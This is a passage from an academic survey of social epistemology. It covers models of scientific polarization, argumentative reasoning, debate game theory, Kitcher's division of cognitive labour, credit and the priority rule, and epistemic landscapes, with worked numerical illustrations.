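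Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the groups ended up polarized, 40% agreed on the better method and 10% agreed on the worse one. They warn that these shares depend on their choice of settings. The clearer result is that greater mistrust left more scientists with the false belief. False beliefs were usually even more common when scientists treated a report from someone with very different views as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

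Their real-world example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe long ones. Most doctors, including Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, attribute the lasting symptoms to earlier damage or to other illnesses. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, who in turn suspect them of serving industry. The simulation shows how such a division could arise without bad faith. It does not show that the two sides have equally good evidence, and randomised trials have found no benefit from long-term antibiotics.

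In both models, a group splits permanently only if people disregard some of the evidence altogether. When *m* was 1, so that nobody ever ignored a colleague completely, O'Connor and Weatherall's groups always reached agreement, though they typically took two or three times as long. O'Connor and Weatherall did not examine whether milder distrust makes a group more accurate by prolonging its disagreement, but they allow that it might. These results therefore do not show that bias about content helps a group and bias about sources harms it.

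Distrust is also useful when some people mislead others. Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking, and used it to circulate misleading results. In a simulation by Holman and Bruner, scientists formed much better beliefs when they could discount a biased colleague. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists should doubt sources whose results persistently differ from most other results, which would protect them from a biased colleague with less risk of dividing the community.

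### Arguing for one's own side

The scientists in these simulations exchange results but cannot exchange arguments. According to the argumentative theory of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. On this theory, confirmation bias is a normal part of producing arguments, because someone who wants to persuade needs reasons for her own side. When two people disagree, each can search for the best case for one view and the worst flaws in the other, which takes less work than both investigating both views. This division of labor succeeds only if people are better at judging other people's arguments than their own, and accept good ones.

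Much of the evidence comes from reasoning problems such as the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

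That figure is too high to be explained by members who could have solved the problem alone. If every group with such a member had succeeded, and no others, only about 40% of groups would have. Discussion seems to have produced correct answers as well as spread them.

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. They gave participants their own earlier arguments disguised as somebody else's. Among those who did not notice the trick, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another, and they rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer.

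These experiments show that biased people can reason well together, but they don't show that bias is an advantage, as Mercier and Sperber's argument requires. Nobody compared the groups with otherwise similar groups of unbiased people, who might have done better still. The selection task also has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, unlike most questions in politics and many in science. If everybody starts with the same opinion, nobody has a motive to attack it, which is how Mercier and Sperber explain groupthink.

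A simulation by Baccini and colleagues (2023) gives further reason for caution. The simulated debaters differed in how strongly they favoured their own side, and group discussion generally made an accurate consensus less likely, except when the people who were right at the start were also the most biased. A community can't arrange for that to happen without already knowing who is right.

The philosopher Uwe Peters applies research on confirmation bias to the role of values in science. Philosophers commonly hold that a value is illegitimate if it drives scientists to confirm a conclusion they have already chosen, and that scientists should counteract it. Peters replies that such values can make a group's inquiry more reliable even when they impair an individual's thinking. If one researcher is determined to show that a chemical is safe and another that it is dangerous, each will check the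 other's work with unusual care. The argument is convincing when opposing values are present and researchers have to answer one another, but not when everyone in a field hopes for the same result or one side has most of the money.

### Virtues that a group can have too much of

Paul Smart introduced the term "mandevillian intelligence" in 2018 for collective success that depends on individuals' intellectual vices, and he counts confirmation bias among them. In 2024, Astola, Bland and Alfano described the reverse case, a "mandevillian vice", which is a trait that is good for a person to have, or admirable in her, but can systematically harm her group. They argue that deference and open-mindedness become such vices when everyone has them.

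For deference, they rely on the problem of the jurors who follow a majority and on a simulation by de Courson and colleagues (2021). People in it either spent resources gathering information or followed others, and some followers preferred unusual opinions. The more successful types multiplied. When people gained too little from having an audience, the information-gatherers died out because followers made more accurate forecasts. With a moderate reward for popularity, a minority of information-gatherers survived and the population as a whole became more accurate. Too large a reward eliminated the followers who preferred unusual opinions, and the information-gatherers disappeared along with them.

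Courts are their main example for open-mindedness. Each lawyer argues one side as forcefully as she can, and an impartial judge or jury listens to both. The judge is more likely than the lawyers to reach the truth, but she depends on their one-sided work, since even-handed lawyers would give her a weaker case for each side. The roles must stay separate because a closed-minded judge would waste the lawyers' efforts, and leaders who reveal their own bias tend to silence dissent.

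Astola and colleagues think one mechanism, which they call dispositional diversity, explains most such cases. They borrow Aristotle's idea that there is one way to be good and many ways to be bad. People who share a virtue therefore resemble one another in that respect, whereas people with different vices behave differently, and the group needs that variety.

Gabriel and O'Connor's simulation is a counterexample, since all its scientists are equally biased and the group still benefits. Astola and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such simulations are unrealistic, because real people differ in how biased they are and play different roles. They are right about real people, but the simulation still shows that a group can benefit from bias without diverse dispositions. Its scientists differ only in their opinions and in the results they have seen. The preferred-action learners of Theorem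 2 likewise all follow the same kind of rule and differ in which option they favour.

The court example is also weaker than it looks, because a lawyer can prosecute one year, defend the next and later become a judge without any change of character. Astola and colleagues reject turn-taking as a source of diversity on the grounds that people cannot easily exchange their dispositions, but this objection doesn't apply to roles. Deference fits their account better, since one or two deferring members helped the group in the earlier example of eleven voters and an adviser. But giving the adviser's opinion two extra votes helped the group more, so a good voting procedure can replace a mixture of characters.

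The examples support the narrower claim that a group benefits if somebody is working on each serious option or arguing for each serious view. Differences in character are one way to achieve this. Astola and colleagues point out that these differences may also be unfair if people of low status are always the ones expected to defer.

### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Mercier and Sperber expect stubborn people to work hard at their arguments, but stubborn people might also avoid arguments that would unsettle them. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study debaters who value the truth but dislike changing their minds.

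In their main version, two debaters hold opinions on three propositions, so there are eight possible positions, one of which is entirely true. An argument such as "P and Q, therefore R" rules out the position on which P and Q are true and R is false. If this is a debater's own position, she moves to one of the nearest positions that remain. Chance decides who speaks next and when the debate ends. At first, Handfield and colleagues allow only arguments that do not rule out the true position. Each debater's payoff is

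*u* = *w* × *v* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs she has at the end, *d* is the number of times she changed her opinion on a proposition, and *w* is the number of changes that she would accept in return for one more true belief.

Suppose a debate would give her three true beliefs but require four changes. If *w* is 2.5, her payoff from the debate is 3.5. Without it, she would on average be right about half the propositions and change nothing, for a payoff of 3.75, so she would rather not debate. If *w* is 4.5, she would rather debate, because her payoff is 9.5 with the debate and only 6.75 without it.

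A debater chooses whose beliefs to use for her premises and for her conclusion, and whether each should be something that person accepts or rejects. These choices give 16 strategies, and refusing to debate is a seventeenth.

| Group | Strategies | How the debater argues | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | from what one debater believes to something that the same debater rejects | forces that debater to change her mind, unless she is already entirely right |
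| Conservative | 6 | in any other way that uses only one debater's beliefs | never unsettles that debater |
| Compromising | 6 | from one debater's beliefs to a conclusion that depends on the other's | may unsettle at least one of them |
| Refusenik | 3 | in a way that unsettles neither, or not at all | nobody changes her mind |

One bold strategy is to argue against oneself by showing that one's own beliefs conflict. Confirmation bias most resembles the conservative strategy of arguing from one's own beliefs to one's own beliefs. Pairs of conservative debaters ended up much less accurate than pairs with at least one bold debater.

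Handfield and colleagues then looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only her own. The table gives examples for debates that average about four turns.

| Weight on truth (*w*) | Best for the pair | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | both compromise | both refuse; or one refuses and the other is conservative |
| 3.5 | one is bold, one compromises | both refuse; or a less rewarding mix of bold and compromising |
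| 9.5 | both are bold | both refuse; or both are bold |

It is always an equilibrium for both debaters to refuse to debate, since nobody can debate alone. The first row includes a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain from a compromising debate but each does better by protecting her own opinions. When the debaters put more weight on truth, there is often an equilibrium in which one argues boldly and the other uses a compromising strategy that disturbs her own opinions less. The second debater free-rides on the first, much as researchers do when they leave risky experiments to their colleagues.

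Debaters who care more about truth usually end up with more accurate beliefs. But in a narrow range of weights on truth, between those at which people refuse to talk and those at which they debate productively, the pair's accuracy falls as the weight, *w*, rises. Before looking for equilibria in this range, Handfield and colleagues excluded every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, which rules out mutual refusal here. No pair of the remaining fixed strategies is stable, so in equilibrium each debater chooses at random among several. She will do so only if those strategies are equally good for her, which depends on what her opponent does.

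As a simplified example, suppose that engaging with Ben makes Ann change her mind twice, and gives her one more true belief if he argues helpfully but none if he does not. She dislikes changing her mind, but values a true belief *w* times as much as she dislikes one change. She is then indifferent between engaging and protecting her opinions when Ben's chance of being helpful, multiplied by *w*, equals 2. That chance is 80% if *w* is 2.5, but only 50% if Ann cares more about the truth and *w* is 4. In equilibrium, Ben's chance of being helpful is the one that leaves Ann indifferent, so he is helpful less often when she values his help more.

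Handfield and colleagues always picked the most accurate equilibrium, so an unlucky choice among equilibria does not explain the fall in accuracy. The fall also appeared when they allowed a low rate of invalid arguments that eliminate the truth. At higher error rates, refusing to debate prevailed over much of the range, because each further argument might lead people away from the truth.

This is inconclusive evidence against the hope that obstinate people will divide the work of argument efficiently. The debaters choose at random among the arguments their strategy allows, and they never look for flaws in an opponent's argument, a task at which Mercier and Sperber think biased people excel. The conflict between individual and group also depends on a motive other than truth. Handfield and colleagues defend the debaters' reluctance to change their minds on the grounds that a refutation shows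 that a position is wrong without showing which of the remaining ones is closer to the truth. But *d* penalizes every change of mind, including a change from a false belief to a true one. A norm of belief would not penalize that last kind of change, so the dilemmas are better evidence that a preference for stable opinions can harm a group than that good epistemic conduct can.

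## How scientists divide themselves among research programmes

A community benefits if somebody keeps working on each serious option, but it also matters how many people do. The division of cognitive labour is the spread of a community's members over different theories, methods or problems. The phrase comes from Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which opens with a fable about the chemists of 1787, who must choose between the phlogiston theory, according to which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. One morning the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures, and once the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides.

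The problem here is that all the scientists respond to the evidence in the same way. None of them has been unlucky with the evidence, as Zollman's scientists were. A ruler who could assign chemists to theories would not put all of them on a theory with a 51% chance of being true, because the community would then have nothing to fall back on if that theory failed. Kitcher thinks it was good that Joseph Priestley and a few others kept trying to make the phlogiston theory work in the 1790s. He also approves of Alexander du Toit, who went on developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Scientists can work on a theory without believing it, so the problem concerns how they divide their work rather than what they believe.

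### An illustration with 100 scientists

Kitcher describes each research programme by a function *p*(*n*), the chance that the programme succeeds if *n* people work on it. He calls this a return function, and most later writers call it a success function. It starts at zero, rises with *n* and levels off at the programme's intrinsic promise, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. There are 100 scientists and two programmes, and for each programme

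*p*(*n*) = *P* × (1 − e^(−0.05*n*))

where *P* is 0.8 for programme A and 0.4 for programme B. Whether one succeeds is independent of whether the other does. The first ten people on A raise its chance of success from zero to 31%. If 90 people are already there, ten more add about a third of a percentage point. The same ten people would give B a 16% chance.

| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
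|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 79.1% | 15.7% | 82.4% |
| 80 | 20 | 78.5% | 25.3% | 84.0% |
| 72 | 28 | 77.8% | 30.1% | 84.5% |
| **68** | **32** | **77.3%** | **31.9%** | **84.6%** |
| 50 | 50 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 83.2% |

The best split is 68 to 32, which cuts the community's risk of complete failure by a quarter compared with putting everyone on A. But if each scientist follows the rule "use the method most likely to succeed", all 100 choose A. Seeing what the others are doing doesn't change this, because a scientist who wants to be on the team with the best chance finds A more attractive as more people join it.

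How much a community gains by dividing its scientists depends on whether both programmes can succeed. Kitcher assumed that they cannot, to keep the algebra simple. Suppose *P* is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and B can work only if A is hopeless. With everyone on A, the community succeeds 60% of the time. With the best split, now 57 to 43, it succeeds 83% of the time. The gain is far larger than in the table because B's successes now all come in cases where A would fail. In this version of the model, somebody should work on B unless A is about 140 times as promising.

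Kitcher also returned to the chemists' choice between theories. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, and let *p* be the chance that a true theory will overcome its present difficulties if enough people work on it. Everyone pursuing the truth is worth *u*₁, everyone pursuing a falsehood costs the same amount, and settling the dispute after a fair trial of both theories is worth a smaller amount, *u*₂. Dividing the work is then better if

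*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is 2% of *u*₁, so the chemists should divide even if a true theory has an even chance of overcoming its difficulties and a settled dispute is worth a tenth as much as having everyone on the right theory from the start.

### What credit-seekers do

Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They want the prize for a discovery, and if a method succeeds, everyone who uses it has an equal chance of winning. Each scientist's chance of winning is therefore *p*(*n*) ÷ *n*, which is low when too many use the same method.

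In the illustration with 100 scientists, suppose that each successful programme brings one prize of the same size. If everyone works on A, each scientist has a 0.8% chance of a prize. The first to move to B has a 2% chance, so she moves, and others follow until nobody would gain by switching. At that point 72 work on A and 28 on B, and everyone's chance is about 1.1%. The community then succeeds 84.5% of the time, less than a tenth of a percentage point below the best possible rate. Scientists who care only about prizes therefore divide the work almost optimally, which scientists who each chose the most promising method could not do.

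The split that credit-seekers produce is close to the best one but not identical. Credit-seekers move until the *average* return is the same on both programmes, whereas the best split equalises the *marginal* return, the amount one more person would add to the community's chance of success. At 72 to 28, one more person on A would add about 0.08 percentage points and one more on B about 0.11. But a credit-seeker on A has no reason to switch, since much of the credit she can expect there is credit her colleagues would otherwise have won.

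With other success functions, the two can be far apart. Suppose ten people are nearly enough to exhaust A, while B needs a great many:

- for A, *p*(*n*) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.5*n*))
- for B, *p*(*n*) = 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.02*n*))

The best split is now 14 on A and 86 on B, which gives the community an 86.5% chance of success. But the credit-seekers all join A, because a hundredth share of an 80% chance (0.8%) is slightly better than the 0.79% chance of a lone worker on B. The community then has an 80% chance of success, the same as if everyone had chosen the more promising programme.

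It could correct this by offering more credit for success on B, but B's prize would have to be about fifteen times as large as A's, even though the discoveries are equally valuable. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren reached a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model of scientific credit. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their main finding is that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure somebody solves them.

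Kitcher also showed that credit-seekers can get stuck on one programme when each programme needs a critical mass. In his example, a programme's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose 30 people are enough to give either programme its full chance of success, 60% for A and 30% for B, and only one of them can succeed. The best arrangement puts at least 30 people on each, for a 90% chance that one succeeds, and credit-seekers would stay at a split of 67 to 33 if they ever reached it. But if all 100 start on A, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, while anyone who moved to B alone would have about 0.1%, so nobody moves. If eight people moved together, each would have a chance of about 0.66%, and others would then follow. Kitcher mischievously suggested that science may benefit from "a certain amount of local autocracy", since a laboratory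 director can take her graduate students with her.

### Why only the first discoverer wins

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and someone who finishes a week later may get almost nothing. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this priority rule as a device for distributing scientists among programmes. Society gains a great deal from the first success but little from repeating it, so it should not reward the second.

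In Kitcher's main model, two programmes never both succeed, so he could not ask whether a second successful programme deserves credit. He also divided a programme's chance of the prize equally among its members. Strevens instead compares ways of rewarding contributions. Under a scheme he calls Marge, a scientist's reward reflects how much she adds to her own programme's chance of success. Unlike Marge, the priority rule takes into account the possibility that the other programme will also succeed. It therefore draws more people to the programme with the higher chance of success, which in Strevens's model brings the community closer to the best split.

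The example with 100 scientists shows why this argument is attractive and how much it depends on the way colleagues share credit. The table assumes that if both programmes succeed, each is equally likely to have succeeded first.

| How the community pays credit | Split between A and B | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| By marginal contribution, to both successful programmes | 57–43 | 84.1% |
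| By marginal contribution, to the first only | 60–40 | 84.3% |
| *Best possible* | *68–32* | *84.6%* |
| In equal shares, to both successful programmes | 72–28 | 84.5% |
| In equal shares, to the first only | 84–16 | 83.5% |

Giving credit only to the first programme to succeed shifts people towards A under either way of sharing the credit. This helps if credit follows contributions, because too few people were on A, but does harm if members have equal chances of receiving it, because too many were already there. All these schemes do better than having everyone on A, so the illustration gives more support to the claim that credit can divide a community between programmes than to the priority rule in particular.

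Credit can also make people work harder. In economists' models of risky projects, researchers who share their results put in too little effort because each waits for the others. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu 2023) shows that the right unequal division of the payoff between the person who makes the breakthrough and her collaborators restores the efficient level of effort, even if nobody can observe how hard the others work. If the winner can't be rewarded for making the breakthrough, dividing the payoff according to each person's effort at that moment also works.

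### Credit for persuading colleagues

The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the mathematician Moshe Shaked studied a different link between credit and truth. In *An economic model of scientific activity and truth acquisition* (1991), they compare scientists to vendors who try to sell findings and theories to their colleagues. They ask whether a scientist who chooses experiments for the credit they will bring her also chooses the ones that would teach people most.

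To answer this, Goldman and Shaked needed a measure of truth possession, which is roughly how much credence people give to the true answer. They proved in *Results on inquiry and truth possession* (1991) that, under a certain assumption, every experiment increases truth possession on average. Suppose one of the doctors from the opening case has a credence of 0.6 that Treatment B cures 60% of patients and not 40%, and she tries it once. If B is the better treatment, her credence in that truth rises to 0.69 after a cure and falls to 0.5 after a failure. Cures are more common than failures, so the average is 0.615. If B is worse, her credence in that truth starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.423 on average. She moves towards the truth on average either way, provided she judges correctly how likely a cure is on each hypothesis.

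When an audience updates in this way, scientists who seek credit have some reason to do useful work. The results that change the audience's opinion most are usually the informative ones, and they lead it towards the truth more often than away from it. Goldman and Shaked also compare experiments by the credit they earn and the truth possession they add. But their theorem is about experiments that somebody performs, and the five doctors went wrong because nobody ran another trial of B. Kitcher and Strevens address that part of the problem, since the scientists they describe earn credit for joining research programmes that few others pursue.

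### What scientists would have to know

Kitcher's egoists can calculate their chances only if they know every programme's success function and how many people are working on it. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) doubted that scientists know either, and used simulations to see what happens if they don't. They placed 500 scientists at random on a grid in which distance stands for how likely people are to hear about each other's work. The scientists chose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. They earned credit under Strevens's Marge scheme, and each counted only the colleagues within a certain radius.

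When every scientist could see all the others, the simulation's result agreed with Strevens's, and most scientists worked on the harder project. As the radius shrank, more of them moved to the easier one. At a radius of 12 units, which covers a little over a third of the grid, a majority worked on the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues thinks that the easier project is short of people and that she would add a lot to it. The same thing would happen in the illustration above, where a community of 20 *should* put everybody on A. If each of the 100 scientists saw only about 20 people and took them for the whole field, all 100 would join A.

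Muldoon and Weisberg argue that if a scientist treated the people she sees as a sample of her field, the sample would be biased, because people mostly talk to others with similar interests. She would also have to know how large the field is, and conference attendance is a poor guide to that.

In the next version of the model, the scientists could see everybody but disagreed about how easy the projects were. This did less damage than limited vision. With the largest errors tested, 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, or nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. In a community of only 50, even small errors misplaced about 17%, this time towards the harder project. When scientists had limited vision and also disagreed about the projects, the errors partly cancelled out at some radii of vision.

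Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a success function could represent. Phlogiston chemistry had no chance of uncovering the principles of chemical reactions, and the programme that took DNA to be the molecule of heredity was bound to succeed. A probability of success such as 0.8 must therefore reflect someone's uncertainty, and colleagues may reasonably differ in how uncertain they are.

Kitcher anticipated the objection that scientists know less than his model assumes. Philosophers who study evidence routinely replace a scientist's rough judgement that one theory is better supported with an exact probability, and he thought it no worse to do the same for her rough sense that too many people are using a method. This is a fair defence of using exact numbers, but it does not cover a scientist whose rough sense is badly mistaken because she hears only from people like herself.

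Muldoon and Weisberg counted how many scientists such mistakes misplace, but did not estimate how many discoveries are lost as a result. In the illustration, moving 12 people from B to A, starting from the best split, lowers the community's chance of success by only about half a percentage point, whereas leaving nobody on B lowers it by five points. Ordinary errors about the odds may therefore do little harm. The serious danger is that a field is so poorly informed that everyone makes the same choice, and Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make this worse by drawing still more people to the favoured programme.

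Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that the distribution of scientists among research programmes depends on institutions inside and outside science, as well as on scientists' own calculations. A funding agency, for example, can see applications from the whole field, even if the applicants can't.

### Herding, haste and fraud

Strevens returned to the priority rule ten years later in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). If all goes well, he writes, scientists explore promising new ideas and stop flocking to fashionable ones that already have enough people. The paper examines how this can go wrong. Caution is one cause of herding. A researcher who needs a publication before her contract ends may prefer a small, safe result on a popular topic to a long shot with a larger expected reward. In *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, Weisberg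 (2013) found that herding among risk-averse scientists was surprisingly robust. Incentives for risky research, like those the US National Science Foundation had recently announced, had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen studied whether credit encourages scientists to be mavericks, who pursue work that is likely to fail but would have a large impact if it succeeded. Each scientist trades impact against both her chance of success and her speed. He found that rational scientists who maximise credit do not form particularly effective communities in this model, although he also discusses a way to avoid the result.

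When only the first discoverer gets credit, scientists can have a reason to publish before checking their results thoroughly. Suppose a scientist has a result that is 80% likely to be correct. Another year of checks would raise this to 95%, but there is a 20% chance that a rival will publish first in the meantime. Even if she gets credit only for correct results, her chance of credit is 80% if she publishes now and 76% (0.8 × 95%) if she waits. In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a biologist recalls a persistent anxiety that another laboratory would "scoop" a year of work. The post also acknowledges that rewarding only the first discoverer encourages people to share discoveries quickly.

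Unreliable results also undermine Strevens's premise that a second success is worth little. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the priority rule, like Kitcher's, depends on strong assumptions about how often findings can be replicated, and that the rule systematically discourages replication. The objection is strong. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 30%, and a study supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable study raises the probability to 63%, and a second raises it to 87%. The second study adds 24 percentage points, compared with 33 for the first, yet the second team gets nothing under a strict priority rule.

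Fraud seems to be the most obvious harm caused by scientists' desire for credit, but Bright's *On fraud* (2017) shows that a scientist who cares only about the truth can also have a reason to lie. This complicates the view of W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote in 1898 that the pure pursuit of truth was the only acceptable motive for a scientist, and the hope of some modern critics that a stronger love of truth would reduce fraud. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of a hypothesis, and an experiment that is right 70% of the time goes against it. She should still be 79% sure. If she expects her colleagues to believe whatever result she announces, she can expect to leave them with more accurate beliefs by faking a favourable one. A credit-seeker in her position might be more honest if she thinks other laboratories will confirm the real result.

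Bright's argument removes an easy remedy for fraud and suggests that a community needs checks on what people report, whatever their motives. It does not show that credit-seekers commit less fraud in practice. Replication is one such check, so it is more troubling if the priority rule discourages it.

### Truth-seekers who ask where they are needed

A scientist who doesn't care about credit may still leave a crowded programme if she asks where her work would most increase the community's chance of finding the truth. If all 100 scientists are on A, she moves to B because her departure lowers A's chance by only about 0.03 percentage points, while having someone on B raises the community's chance by 0.4 points overall. If the scientists keep choosing this way, one at a time, they stop at 68 to 32, a better division than the credit-seekers reached. They also avoid the problem that Kitcher solved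 with laboratory directors. When A has 100 people and needs only 30, a truth-seeker loses nothing by leaving, even if one person on B can do very little.

Kitcher recognised this possibility. He distinguished a scientist's wish to reach the truth herself from her wish that the community should reach it, and called people "altruistically rational" if they would work for the community's sake on a theory they consider inferior. He thought that this ideal differed from what philosophers had traditionally meant by rationality, and that redefining the word would not remove the problem. He is right that the two norms differ, but the comparison shows that his case for the first half of the independence thesis depends on the norm "use the method most likely to succeed". It fails for the norm "work where you add most", which an individual can also follow.

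The better norm doesn't make credit useless. A truth-seeker needs the same information about success functions and colleagues as a credit-seeker, so Muldoon and Weisberg's objection applies to her too. She may also lack a reason to work hard. At the best split, one more scientist adds only about 0.09 percentage points to the community's chance, so someone who finds the work a burden might leave it to others, like the idle member of the prize committee. A credit-seeker has about a 1% chance of winning something for herself. In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), Zollman used an economic model to examine both supposed benefits of credit, more effort and a better allocation of it, and reached mixed conclusions.

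### Different weights for the same values

Kitcher credits Thomas Kuhn with posing the problem of divided labour in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn's own answer is that scientists agree a good theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, but have no formula for combining these values, so two people who hold all of them can weigh them differently. When a new theory appears, some will therefore find it better than the old one and others won't. This spreads the risk across both theories without requiring prizes or calculations about other people. If everyone applied the same formula, either nobody would develop the new theory far enough to give it a fair test or everybody would abandon the old one at once.

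Suppose theory A scores 8 for accuracy and 6 for scope, and theory B scores 5 and 8. A scientist who gives accuracy more than 40% of the weight prefers A. If the weights that 100 scientists give to accuracy are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 60 of them will work on A and 40 on B, each on the theory she thinks better. Nobody has to act against her own judgement, which is the great advantage of Kuhn's account over Kitcher's.

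Its weakness is that nothing steers the community towards the right division. If everyone gives accuracy at least half of the weight, all 100 choose A. Kitcher makes a similar point about continental drift. If accepting drift in the 1920s was as reasonable as rejecting it, the community would have done better with a more even split than the one that left du Toit in a tiny minority. Unlike a scientist who consults only her own values, a credit-seeker has a reason to respond to such an imbalance.

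In *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) simulated scientists who judge the same work by different but legitimate standards. They call this variation in standards evaluative diversity. They had in mind cases such as early research on photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 because he wanted to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with other aims reused parts of both.

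In the simulation, an approach to a problem consists of ten design choices with two options each. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that looks bad by itself may be part of an excellent combination. In every round, each of 30 scientists alters one choice and keeps the change if she likes the result better. She then looks at what her neighbours in the network have shared and adopts anything she likes better. A parameter *d* sets how often the scientists' standards differ. At 0 they agree on the score of every approach, and at 1 they may disagree about everything. Michelini and Osorio ran each setting 500 times and measured the scientists' average satisfaction, by their own standards, after 150 rounds.

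Scientists with the same standards did better in a ring than in a complete network, as in Zollman's simulations. Those with different standards did best in a complete network, but only if they shared every approach they tried, including those they rejected. An approach that one scientist rejects may be useful to a colleague, which Michelini and Osorio call "proxy serendipity". Their historical example is Lavoisier, who used the results of chemists who believed in phlogiston. With a complete network and full sharing, a diverse community overtook the best uniform one once *d* reached about 0.3, although uniform communities were ahead for the first 30 or 40 rounds. When scientists shared only their favourite approaches, or were connected in a ring, much of what they discovered never reached the person who could have used it.

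Credit discourages such openness. Scientists get little credit for writing up approaches they have rejected, and doing so takes time, so they may all keep their failures to themselves even though everyone would gain if all shared them. Michelini and Osorio compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They see promise in the philosopher Samantha Copeland's proposal to reward everyone who contributed to a discovery, including people who only inspired it. This is nearly the opposite of the priority rule.

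The simulation supports Kuhn only partly. Its scientists spread out across research programmes without any incentive to do so, and they learn from one another although they disagree. But its measure of success suits research in which people legitimately want different things. When Michelini and Osorio treated one scientist's standards as correct and judged everybody by them, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and they did worse the more diverse they were. Kuhn expects scientists to disagree for a while and then accept the better theory together. The simulated scientists can't do this because their standards never change, so a scientist with the wrong standards never adopts the approach that is best by the correct standards.

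## Copying the best solution found so far

In Michelini and Osorio's model, scientists adopt a colleague's approach whenever they prefer it to their own. If they all judged approaches by the same standard, the obvious policy would be to copy whoever is doing best. This is reasonable for an individual, but if everyone does it, the group will soon be working on a single approach, and its search may end at a mediocre one.

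Philosophers use epistemic landscapes to study the problem. A landscape represents a research topic, and each point on it is an approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. Similar approaches lie close together. A point's height represents the worth of what that approach can reveal. Someone who improves her approach by small changes climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, where every small change would make her approach worse. If there is a higher hill elsewhere, she is stuck on a local peak.

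In this invented example, twelve approaches lie in a row.

| Approach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 3 | 5 | **6** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | **10** | 8 |

Ana uses approach 2, Ben approach 7 and Cara approach 5. They compare results, and Ben and Cara copy Ana, whose result is best. Ana has nobody to copy, so she tries a small change and moves up to approach 3. A round later all three use approach 3, which has a worth of 6. The approaches on either side are worse, so the search ends.

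Without any copying, Ben would have reached approach 11, worth 10, in four rounds. Even two rounds of separate work would have been enough, because Ben would then have been at approach 9, worth 7, and copying the leader would have taken all three up the higher hill. Unlike the five doctors, nobody here had bad luck or a misleading result. Ana's approach was the best of the three when the others copied it.

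### Followers and mavericks

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) compared three kinds of scientist on a landscape of 101 × 101 approaches with two hills and a large worthless plain. "Controls" ignore their colleagues and climb by trial and error. "Followers" move to the best adjacent approach that somebody has already tried. "Mavericks" prefer adjacent approaches that nobody has tried.

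Groups of ten mavericks nearly always found both peaks, in 80 rounds on average. Groups of ten controls usually found both, but half of the successful groups needed more than 2,500 rounds. Groups of ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable approaches that the community explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this increase was more than the mavericks could have achieved by themselves, and concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to do better work.

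*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identified two errors in the computer code. Followers moved to a tried approach even when it was only as good as their own, so a lone follower on the plain moved back and forth forever between a new approach and her old one. Controls on the plain stood still 98% of the time. Correcting the errors changed the ranking.

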